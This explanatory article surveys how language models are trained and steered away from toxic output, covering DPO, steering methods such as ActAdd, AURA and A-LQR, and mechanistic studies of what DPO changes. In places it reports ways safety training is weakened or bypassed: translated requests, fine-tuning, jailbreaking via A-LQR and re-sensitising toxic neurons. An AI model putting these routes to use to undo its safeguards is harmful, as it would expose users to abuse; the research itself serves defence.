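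For the flatmate request, the model might reason that the user is angry about a real problem, that the policy allows blunt language between private people, and that the insult doesn't attack a protected group. It could then write a rude but fairly mild message. If the user asked for an insult about the flatmate's religion, the same reasoning would lead the model to write only about the dishes. InstructGPT's reward model gave a single score without reasons, so it could not explicitly teach this distinction.

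*STAR-1* (2025) is an open version that needs only about 1,000 examples. Earlier work had not released policies or data that others could use, so STAR-1's developers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based partly on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

### What the companies do now

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that reasoning allows its models to follow the specific policies it has set. It credits improvements in Astra's alignment to changes ranging from what the pre-training data contains to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning. In March, it had written that different kinds of behaviour often need different training techniques, and that deliberative alignment is "not a complete solution". One reason OpenAI gives is that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave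 differently in a new situation.

OpenAI is also looking for new ways to help models internalise the principles in its revised Model Spec. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this effort with Anthropic's constitutional approach.

Anthropic still uses a modified form of Constitutional AI. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists the method alongside human feedback and training in selected character traits. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it said Claude uses to write training conversations and rank possible answers. The new document is much longer than the roughly ten short principles used in 2022, and it explains the reasons for its guidance.

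Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a mixture of human and AI feedback. The reward combines the outputs of two models, a reward model trained on human preferences and a "critic" prompted to grade answers against set criteria.

All three companies therefore use AI judgements as well as human ones. None has published its full training method, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributes to a chatbot's low toxicity.

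### DPO, a simpler way to learn from preferences

Reinforcement learning requires a separate reward model and a great deal of fresh text from the model in training. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers. Researchers who study detoxification often use it because they can run it on a modest budget. The loss for one pair is

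loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

The symbols have nearly the same meanings as before:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In detoxification, y⁺ is polite and y⁻ is toxic.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before DPO began.
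- β is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.
- σ is the same function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the polite answer and −3 for the toxic one. The polite answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the toxic one is about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss has fallen to about 0.474.

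A larger β makes the loss fall sooner. With β = 0.5, the same change would reduce it to 0.08, and training would then do little to move the model further from its starting point.

The formula comes from the reinforcement learning objective. For the model that maximizes this objective, an answer's reward equals β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Substituting this difference into the reward model's pairwise loss gives the DPO loss.

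The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.474, even though both answers have become less likely. The lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which might be better or worse. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more polite, and researchers still have to test what it writes. The loss also doesn't specify which parts of the network change to produce the new probabilities.

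### How much the choice of method matters

Jain and colleagues used their multilingual test to compare ways of training on preferences. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and IPO, a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting. They used models of about 1, 7 and 13 billion weights that other researchers had trained on the same data with different methods. The differences in toxicity were negligible, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) below 0.1.

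Fine-tuned models were less toxic than base models. Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and the gap between the two groups was about 0.4 on the same measure. Models trained on preferences were only marginally less toxic than models trained to follow instructions. Jain and colleagues suggest that the preference data may matter more than the algorithm, which fits the results for InstructGPT, whose contractors had put helpfulness first.

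One study compared human and AI feedback using two models built on Google's Gemma 7B. The model trained on AI preferences was less toxic in English, but the one trained on human preferences was less toxic in the other languages. In a summary of the study, Jain and colleagues limit the advantage of AI feedback to the languages that the training targets.

The comparison is too small to show which kind of feedback is better, and the two models probably differed in more than the source of their feedback. Perspective scored the models, and Jain and colleagues point out that language models may judge toxicity more like Perspective than like a person. If so, a model trained on AI feedback would score well partly because it had learned to avoid the obvious words that Perspective flags.

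### From English to other languages

Most preference data is in English, so developers need to know whether the training also works in other languages. In 2024, Xiaochen Li, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach applied DPO to several multilingual models using only English preference pairs. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The effect was generally stronger in languages whose sentences the model represented similarly to their English translations.

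Jain and colleagues compared two finished Gemma models that had both learned from English preferences, and the one that was less toxic in English was more toxic in other languages. This seems to be evidence against transfer between languages, but Li, Yong and Bach tested transfer better by measuring the same model before and after training. Jain and colleagues suspect that DPO had weakened their model's command of other languages.

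Training a model in English to avoid toxic answers can also reduce toxicity in other languages, but a low score in English doesn't guarantee a low score in Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average toxicity score was 0.197 in the languages with the most available text and 0.216 in those with the least. This gap is small, and Perspective's uneven treatment of languages could explain some of it. Refusals seem to carry over to other languages less well than polite continuations do. Several teams cited by Jain and colleagues found that a harmful request that a model refuses in English may succeed when translated.

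### How later fine-tuning weakens the training

Companies often take a finished chat model and fine-tune it for a task such as coding or customer service. This can weaken its training to avoid toxic answers, even when the new data is harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model's rate of fully harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 0.3% to 16%.

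That experiment measured compliance with harmful requests. In 2024, Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell studied toxicity itself in Gemma, Llama and Phi models. They found that a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary data could significantly change how toxic a model was, and that the toxicity of versions made by the public was hard to predict.

Fine-tuning a chat model on a new task can weaken its safety training because the loss for the new task usually contains no term for the old behaviour. For example, if changing a weight improves the model's code, training makes the change even if it also makes refusals less likely. Research surveyed in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) also suggests that safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, such as the opening words of a refusal. If later fine-tuning teaches the model to begin every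 answer helpfully, the safety training would then do little to keep the rest of the answer safe.

The damage fine-tuning does to safety training varies a great deal. Han and Takahashi scored how safely publicly available versions of two small models responded to harmful requests. Eight relatives of a Llama model with about one billion weights scored an average of 4.9 points out of 100 below the official chat version, or about 3.1 points below it when the original base model, which never had chat training, is excluded. A coding version lost 3 points, while another version became 6 points safer. Four versions of a Qwen model showed no average drop. The audit covered only a few hand-picked models, so it can't show how common severe damage is, but harmless fine-tuning clearly doesn't always destroy safety training.

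Ordinary users of a chatbot can't change its weights, so this weakness mostly concerns people who adapt a model for others. They can mix safety examples into the new training data, or limit how much fine-tuning changes the parts of the model that matter most for safety. Developers can also try to make the original training more resistant to later changes. If the damage is already done, they can retrain the model briefly on safe answers, add a change to the weights that restores the lost behaviour, or adjust its activations as it generates text.

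Repairs can have side effects. Han and Takahashi added a small correction to the weights of the Llama versions, which raised their average safety score by 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a larger increase in over-refusal and a larger loss of general ability. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can also screen their customers' data for abuse, but screening won't catch a harmless dataset that weakens the model by accident. The only way to detect that is to repeat the toxicity tests after fine-tuning.

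## Steering a model away from toxic text

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer can strengthen it or switch it off without retraining the model. It also needs little data. Some of the methods below use a few dozen example sentences, and one uses a single pair of words. The main difficulty is reducing toxic text without degrading the harmless text that makes up most of a model's output.

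### An early comparison of control methods

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used "steering" for any way of controlling what a model writes, including further training. They tried five methods on the small version of GPT-2. Two involved further training, one on non-toxic web documents alone and the other on a mixture of toxic and non-toxic documents, each beginning with a marker that showed which it was. The other three did not change the model's weights. A word filter set the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero, and vocabulary shifting raised the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) altered the model's activations at every step, using a classifier to find changes that would make the text look less toxic.

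The figures below are toxicity probabilities, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 88% | 48% |
| Training with markers | 84% | 44% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% |
| Training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

The word filter hardly helped, probably because a model can insult people without swearing. PPLM has the lowest figures, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone, so Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. The model trained on non-toxic text scored 23% on non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations. With ten, it would have scored about 10% if every prompt carried the same risk, which is better than PPLM's 17%. Prompts differ in risk, so its score with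 ten would be somewhere between 10% and 23%, and these figures don't show which method was better.

Researchers now mostly use "steering" for methods that, like PPLM, change a model's activations. The newer methods are much faster than PPLM because they compute most of the change in advance.

### Shifting activations along a direction

The basic method uses the toxicity direction v, which is a layer's average activations on toxic text minus its average on non-toxic text. As the model generates text, the method replaces that layer's activations h with h − αv for every token, where α sets the strength of the steering.

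Suppose that a layer has only two activations and that the toxicity direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. While the model writes an insult, the activations are (2, 1). Their projection, which measures how far they lie along the direction, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new projection is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so the activations no longer have a component along the toxicity direction.

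Now suppose the model is writing a recipe and its activations are already (0.8, −0.6). The same fixed shift moves them to (−0.4, −2.2), with a projection of −2. The recipe had no toxicity to remove, and its activations may now be unlike any the model produced in training, so later layers may handle them badly.

Removing the projection, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, would leave this recipe unchanged. But harmless text rarely has a projection of exactly zero. The direction may also carry information about anger or informality, for example, and setting the projection to zero every time would erase that information too.

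Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the damage in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Without steering, their model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man in a forest. When a fixed shift steered it away from bananas, it wrote about creating an instance of a class, as if in a programming tutorial.

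### ActAdd and inference-time intervention

The least demanding steering method is ActAdd, short for activation addition, which Alexander Turner and colleagues describe in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher pads them to the same length, runs both through the model, and subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" at one layer. The researcher then multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer, near the beginning of the user's prompt.

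Turner and colleagues tested ActAdd on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. On 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.127 to 0.101, but the perplexity of the output rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On a set of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, the score fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, and perplexity more than doubled. Another method, which combined the predictions of several models with a classifier, did better on all these measures. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that ActAdd is not the strongest method, but anyone who can read and change a model's activations can try it within minutes, without training data.

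Kenneth Li and colleagues developed a more selective method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each head's activations and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. They then shifted the activations of only the highest-ranked heads. The size of each shift is a chosen strength multiplied by the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction of the shift.

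Researchers designed this method to make answers more truthful, and others have since applied it to toxicity. It shifts only selected heads, so it disturbs less of the model than shifting a whole layer does. However, those heads receive the same shift whether or not the model is writing toxic text.

### Damping and remapping neurons

*Whispering Experts* introduced AURA, which multiplies activations instead of shifting them. Here a neuron is a single number in a layer's output. Xavier Suau and colleagues treated every neuron as a possible detector of toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments through the model and recorded each neuron's highest value for each comment. From these values they calculated each neuron's AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A neuron that carries no information about toxicity has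 an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1.

AURA multiplies the output of every neuron whose AUROC is above 0.5 by

1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and one with 0.9 keeps a fifth. Scaling the output this way disrupts harmless text less than a fixed shift does, because it changes weakly active neurons very little. Halving an activation of 4 removes 2, while halving one of 0.2 removes only 0.1.

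Steering reduced Mistral 7B's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia from 6.24 to 6.96. Human raters found the continuations from steered models about half as toxic on average. Perplexity on toxic comments rose by a median of 193, so predictions worsened mostly on the kind of text that steering was meant to suppress.

Completely silencing the best detectors worked even better on Mistral, lowering toxicity to 0.103 with a smaller rise in perplexity. But unlike AURA, this method requires choosing how many detectors to silence. The right number differs between models, and silencing too many destroys a model's ability to write.

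A developer can also make AURA permanent by multiplying the weights that produce each neuron's output by the factor AURA would apply to that output. The model then behaves exactly as it would with steering and runs no slower than the original. Whether a method counts as steering or as changing weights therefore depends partly on how the developer implements it.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, address a different weakness of fixed shifts, which is that they can push activations too far. Their method, AcT (activation transport), tries to give toxic text the same spread of activations as non-toxic text. Suppose that one neuron has values of 2, 4 and 6 on three toxic sentences and 0, 1 and 2 on three non-toxic ones. The averages differ by 3, so a fixed shift would turn the toxic values into −1, 1 and 3, two of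 which lie outside the non-toxic range. AcT sorts both lists, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on, and fits a straight line through the pairs:

new value = 0.5 × old value − 1

Halving each value and subtracting 1 turns 2, 4 and 6 into exactly 0, 1 and 2. Rodríguez and colleagues fit a line of this kind for every neuron, one layer at a time, so that the lines for later layers account for the changes to earlier ones. They leave a value unchanged if it falls outside the range of the toxic examples. A strength between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards its new position.

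On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, AcT reduced the share of Llama 3 8B's continuations that were toxic from 5.80% to 1.35%, as measured by a RoBERTa classifier. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose by about half a point. The simpler version, which only shifts each neuron's average, reduced the toxic share to 1.38%, so matching the whole spread of values made no measurable difference to toxicity here. AcT also changes every value inside the toxic range, and in a real model most of that range will overlap with harmless text.

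### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A difference of averages can mix toxicity with other subjects, so sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for narrower directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of about 25,000 directions for the small GPT-2, which has 768 activations per layer. Researchers call these directions features, and many seem to correspond to something a person can name.

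Goyal and colleagues fed the model a list of profane and derogatory terms and noted which features responded most strongly or most often. They checked descriptions of these features by hand and kept between three and eight per layer. They then subtracted a multiple of a feature's direction from the activations, in one of three ways:

- Constant steering changes every token.
- Per-input steering changes the whole text, but only if at least one token activates a toxic feature above a threshold.
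- Per-token steering changes only the tokens that activate a toxic feature.

The experiments used the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured toxicity with the open classifier Detoxify. Strong constant steering brought GPT-2's toxicity almost to zero, but a judge model rated nearly all of the output incoherent. The conditional versions kept more of the text readable but removed less toxicity. Steering worked much better on the larger Gemma 2 2B. The strongest constant steering lowered its toxicity score to 0.11 and left about as much of its text fluent as before.

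GPT-2's scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed even at the steering strength that ruined its writing. The largest drop was about 6%. Such tests typically involve choosing between given answers, which a model can still do when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Stable test scores are therefore weak evidence that steering has left a model's writing intact.

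Features have the advantage that a person can inspect them before using them. When steered, the chat version of Gemma could still explain why racial slurs are harmful, although it garbled some of the slurs. Toxicity was 0.062 higher on average when the dictionary had about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, because the larger dictionary split toxicity into several narrow features and steering with one of them missed the rest. Steering with the sum of the toxic features removed most of this increase.

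### Gates that decide when and where to steer

Per-token steering either changes a token or leaves it alone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues developed a gradual version called DSAS, which works with most steering methods. At each layer, a small classifier estimates how much a token's activations resemble those of toxic text. Its output, g, lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate:

new activations = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

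In the earlier example, the insult at (2, 1) might have a gate value of 0.9. It would then move to (0.92, −0.44), close to the (0.8, −0.6) that the fixed shift would give. The recipe at (0.8, −0.6) might have a gate value of 0.05, so it would move only to (0.74, −0.68), whereas the fixed shift would move it to (−0.4, −2.2).

The researchers trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They first compressed each list of activations to five numbers, because a classifier trained on so few examples can easily learn accidental differences between the two groups. In the banana experiment, the model with gates continued the fairy tale with an old man who had many children.

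The researchers tested DSAS on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, the collection of prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies. For every method, they picked the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, by at most 3%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of toxic replies was 29.39% without steering, 14.19% with an ungated shift and 9.79% with DSAS. It was 11.13% with CAST, an older gate that makes a yes-or-no decision. For Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 18.53% to 0.91% when the researchers trained the gates together with the steering.

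Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) object in *GAPS* that even a gated method changes every neuron when it intervenes. Many neurons carry no information about toxicity, and others may already have values typical of harmless text. GAPS adds two checks for each neuron. The first uses AUROC, as AURA does, to permanently exclude neurons that can't reliably separate toic from non-toxic text. The second compares the neuron's current value with its usual values on both kinds of text, and allows a change only if the value is more likely on toxic text. For a neuron that averages 3 on toxic text and 1 on harmless text, with the same spread around both, GAPS steers only when the value is above 2.

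For Gemma 3 4B, toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone and to 0.48% with GAPS added, under the same limits on damage. The improvement was smaller for Qwen 3 1.7B, from 4.06% to 2.32%. For Qwen, the check on current values worked better without the other check, lowering the rate to 1.86%. Fereidouni and colleagues tested only these two fairly small models, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

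### Steering as feedback control

All these methods calculate the correction for each layer without predicting whether later layers will amplify or cancel it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) address this problem with A-LQR, a method introduced in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. It is based on the linear quadratic regulator, an engineering technique from 1960 for keeping a changing system close to a target with little effort.

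At each layer, A-LQR measures the projection of the activations on a direction that points from toxic to non-toxic text. It compares the result with a target and makes a correction in proportion to the gap:

gap = target − projection

correction = gap × K × direction

K is a table of numbers, different for each layer, that adjusts the size and direction of the correction. If K left the correction unchanged and the target were 0, A-LQR would move (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), as in the first example, and would not change text already at the target. It would move text beyond the target back towards it, so the method can still alter text that was never toxic.

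The researchers choose K to minimise the sum, over all layers, of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the correction. This requires knowing how a small change at one layer affects the next. That effect depends on the text, and calculating it for every token would be very slow. They found that the effect was similar enough across texts to calculate K once and reuse it, although the similarity was weaker in the middle layers. The gap to the target is still measured for every token.

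In April 2026, Skifstad and colleagues reported tests on eight models. They sampled 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, ran the test five times, and counted toxic continuations with a RoBERTa classifier. They tuned each method for low toxicity and varied wording, and used MMLU and perplexity as checks for damage. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Toxic continuations | MMLU | Perplexity of output |
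|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.14% | 66.0% | 6.74 |
| AcT | 1.04% | 67.0% | 7.46 |
| AcT, averages only | 0.72% | 66.1% | 7.92 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.64% | 62.1% | 9.39 |
| ActAdd | 0.56% | 47.8% | 12.56 |
| A-LQR | 0.12% | 67.1% | 8.35 |

A-LQR was clearly the most effective method, and it did not lower the MMLU score. However, perplexity rose by nearly a quarter, which suggests that the method affected the writing. GPT-2 produced incoherent text when steered with a sparse autoencoder, which is a reason to give the rise in perplexity more weight than the MMLU score.

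ActAdd was second best at reducing toxicity, but it severely lowered the model's MMLU score. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores about 25%, and ActAdd erased nearly half of the model's lead over guessing. Rodríguez and colleagues had tested ActAdd on the same model and found that it barely worked, reducing toxic continuations from 5.80% to 5.57%, but did not harm the MMLU score. They had accepted only settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than one point. The two teams' other settings may also have differed, but much of the difference in results probably comes from how much damage each team was willing to accept.

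### How far toxicity fell

Skifstad and colleagues write that A-LQR made toxic output about 30 to more than 50 times rarer. Dividing their own figures gives a wider range:

| Model | No steering | A-LQR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 110 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% | 0.18% | 23 times |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40% | 0.12% | 28 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% | 0.12% | 43 times |
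| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26% | 0.14% | 30 times |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% | 0.12% | 27 times |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72% | 0.22% | 17 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64% | 1.12% | 5 times |

Results for the four models in the paper's main comparison (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and the two larger Qwen models) range from 17 to 43 times. The largest model has the weakest result, which may be a coincidence, since Skifstad and colleagues had too little computing power to test the largest models fully. The weak result still matters for anyone hoping to use the method on a commercial chatbot, which is likely to be larger than most of the models in the table.

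The reduction factors are also unstable, because they depend on very few toxic texts. A rate of 0.12% is six toxic continuations out of 5,000. If the continuations were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%, and the reduction for Llama 3 8B anywhere from 20 to more than 100 times. For Llama 3.2 1B, one more toxic continuation would have lowered the factor from 110 to 73. It is safer to compare the counts. On Llama 3 8B, A-LQR left six toxic continuations and ActAdd left 28, a difference too large to be due to chance. On Qwen 2.5 14B the counts were six and eight, too close to show which method reduces toxicity more, although ActAdd again lowered the MMLU score much more.

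At such low rates, the classifier's mistakes matter as much as the model's behaviour. Some of the six texts it flagged may be harmless, and it may have missed abuse in the other 4,994. Rodríguez and colleagues also scored their texts with a judge model, which labelled 6.68% of the continuations from Llama 3 8B with AcT as toxic, compared with the classifier's 1.35%. Steering reduced toxicity on both measures, by a factor of more than four on the classifier's and just over two on the judge's. Skifstad and colleagues report only the classifier's figures for toxicity. A judge might find several times as many toxic texts after A-LQR, particularly if the examples used to define its toxicity direction failed to capture hatred expressed in polite language.

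The rate also applies only to prompts like those in the test. With a direction taken from RealToxicityPrompts, A-LQR also reduced toxic output from Llama 3 8B on a second dataset, the comments that Jigsaw collected, from 7.18% to 0.24%. This makes it less likely that the method works on only one dataset. Prompts designed to provoke abuse are harder, and even the best method that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried on Qwen 2.5 7B left about one reply in ten toxic. Someone who controls the activations can also steer a model toward harmful output. Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to jailbreak models, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the directions they found could be used to make a model more toxic.

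## What DPO changes inside a model, and whether steering can imitate it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which affect the text only through the activations the model computes with them. If researchers knew how DPO (fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) alters the activations, they could try to make the same changes without training the model. Two studies of how DPO reduces toxicity agree that it leaves most of what produces toxic text in place, but they explain the reduction differently.

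### Neurons that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the medium-sized GPT-2, which has 24 layers. Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a component that processes one token at a time, and each MLP in this model has 4,096 units called neurons. A neuron has two fixed lists of numbers, which are part of the model's weights. Its key vector, k, determines which activations it responds to. Its value vector, v, is what it adds to the activations, multiplied by an activation score, m, that measures how strongly it responds. For incoming activations x,

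m = f(k · x)

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_Nv_N

To compute k · x, the model multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values at or just below zero.

The insult in the earlier example has activations x = (2, 1). For a neuron with k = (1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), k · x is 2.5, so m is about 2.5 and the neuron adds about (1.5, 2) to the activations. Its value vector equals the toxicity direction in that example, so the neuron makes the next word more likely to be toxic.

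To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a text is toxic:

P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

Here x̄ is the average of the final layer's activations over the text, σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets the list of numbers w and the constant b. The probe was trained on about 560,000 comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The list w is a toxicity direction.

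The researchers then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to w. They checked which tokens each value vector made more likely. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another promoted "idiots" and "stupid", and several promoted obscenities.

### How GPT-2 bypassed them after DPO

For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output. To produce the toxic one, they used the probe to guide PPLM, the early steering method that Gehman and colleagues had also tested. Training lowered the model's average Perspective score on the 1,199 challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model wrote an obscenity, while the trained model wrote "it. I think she's very much aware of the fact that".

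Training barely changed the weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the weights before and after, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The toxic value vectors were practically unchanged, but the activation scores of the toxic neurons dropped. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, a shift that kept activations away from the values that toxic neurons respond to.

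In the example, the offset might move the incoming activations from (2, 1) to (0.4, −0.3). Then k · x is only 0.25 and m is about 0.15, so the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its weights have not changed.

If this is right, making the neurons more sensitive should bring the toxicity back. In the example, multiplying k by ten raises k · x to 2.5 again. Lee and colleagues did this to seven of the model's 98,304 neurons, and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency. The published version of the paper also covers Llama 2, whose neurons each have a gate that can block their output. They found that DPO shut off Llama 2's toxic neurons through these gates.

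The experiment shows that the toxic neurons still work after DPO, but it is weaker evidence that DPO reduces toxicity by bypassing them. This is because making seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive would probably make any model more toxic, whatever DPO had done to it.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested the explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, all without chat training, using 24,576 pairs built in the same way. They gave each model the same 1,199 prompts, always took the most likely next token, and scored the output with Detoxify.

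Their main tool was activation patching, which shows what a chosen group of neurons contributes:

1. Run the DPO-trained model on the prompts and record each neuron's average activation score over 20 generated tokens.
2. Run the original model, replacing the scores of the chosen neurons with those averages.
3. Measure how toxic the output is.

If the toxic neurons accounted for the whole effect, patching them alone would make the original model about as polite as the DPO-trained one. Yang and colleagues patched the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Llama's toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO had lowered it to 0.241. The share of the effect that these neurons explain is therefore

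(0.496 − 0.488) / (0.496 − 0.241) = 3%

The share was 2.5% for Gemma, 16.5% for Mistral and 24% for GPT-2. Under a stricter definition, which required at least one toxic word among the ten tokens closest to a neuron's value vector, only 59 neurons in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models counted as toxic. These explained about 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the others. Lee and colleagues had found a real mechanism, but they had worked it out mainly in GPT-2, where it explains the largest share of the effect.

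### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron pushed the activations along the probe's direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity afterwards, and the others pushed more. These opposing changes largely cancel out, leaving a net reduction.

They sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation score was positive or negative before DPO. The last two columns give each group's share of these neurons.

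| Value vector points | Score before DPO | Change in score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the kind of neuron in the first row. The neurons in the last two rows have the opposite effect. Some have value vectors that point roughly opposite to the vector for an obscenity, so a higher score makes that obscenity less likely.

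In Llama, patching the first group of neurons lowered toxicity only to 0.488. Adding the fourth group lowered it to 0.465, the second to 0.391 and the third to 0.278. Patching all four achieved about 85% of the reduction from DPO, which lowered toxicity to 0.241. In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because patching left out the neurons that DPO had shifted in the wrong direction. Patching only those neurons made every model more toxic and raised GPT-2's score from 0.545 to 0.853.

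The changes in the third column follow from how the researchers sorted the neurons, so the four groups are less of a discovery than they may appear. DPO hardly alters the value vectors, so a neuron whose vector points towards toxicity can push less in that direction only if its score falls. The groups also cover every possible combination, so patching all four means patching every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was almost zero.

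The patching results are more informative because they show that DPO's effect comes from a slight imbalance among hundreds of thousands of small changes, and that the probe's direction helps identify which changes matter. However, the four-way sorting depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, roughly for obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of the neurons pointed towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another.

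### Simple steering compared with DPO

Both studies also compared DPO with basic steering, using the probe's direction at the final layer. Yang and colleagues obtained these Detoxify scores:

| Model | Untreated | Probe steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

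DPO reduced toxicity more than steering in every model, though only narrowly in Gemma. In Mistral, steering achieved half of DPO's reduction. The comparison depends on the strength of the steering, which Yang and colleagues set at a level that largely preserved the quality of the text. A stronger setting lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.267, still above DPO's score, but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 15 to 34. The untreated model's perplexity was about 7.

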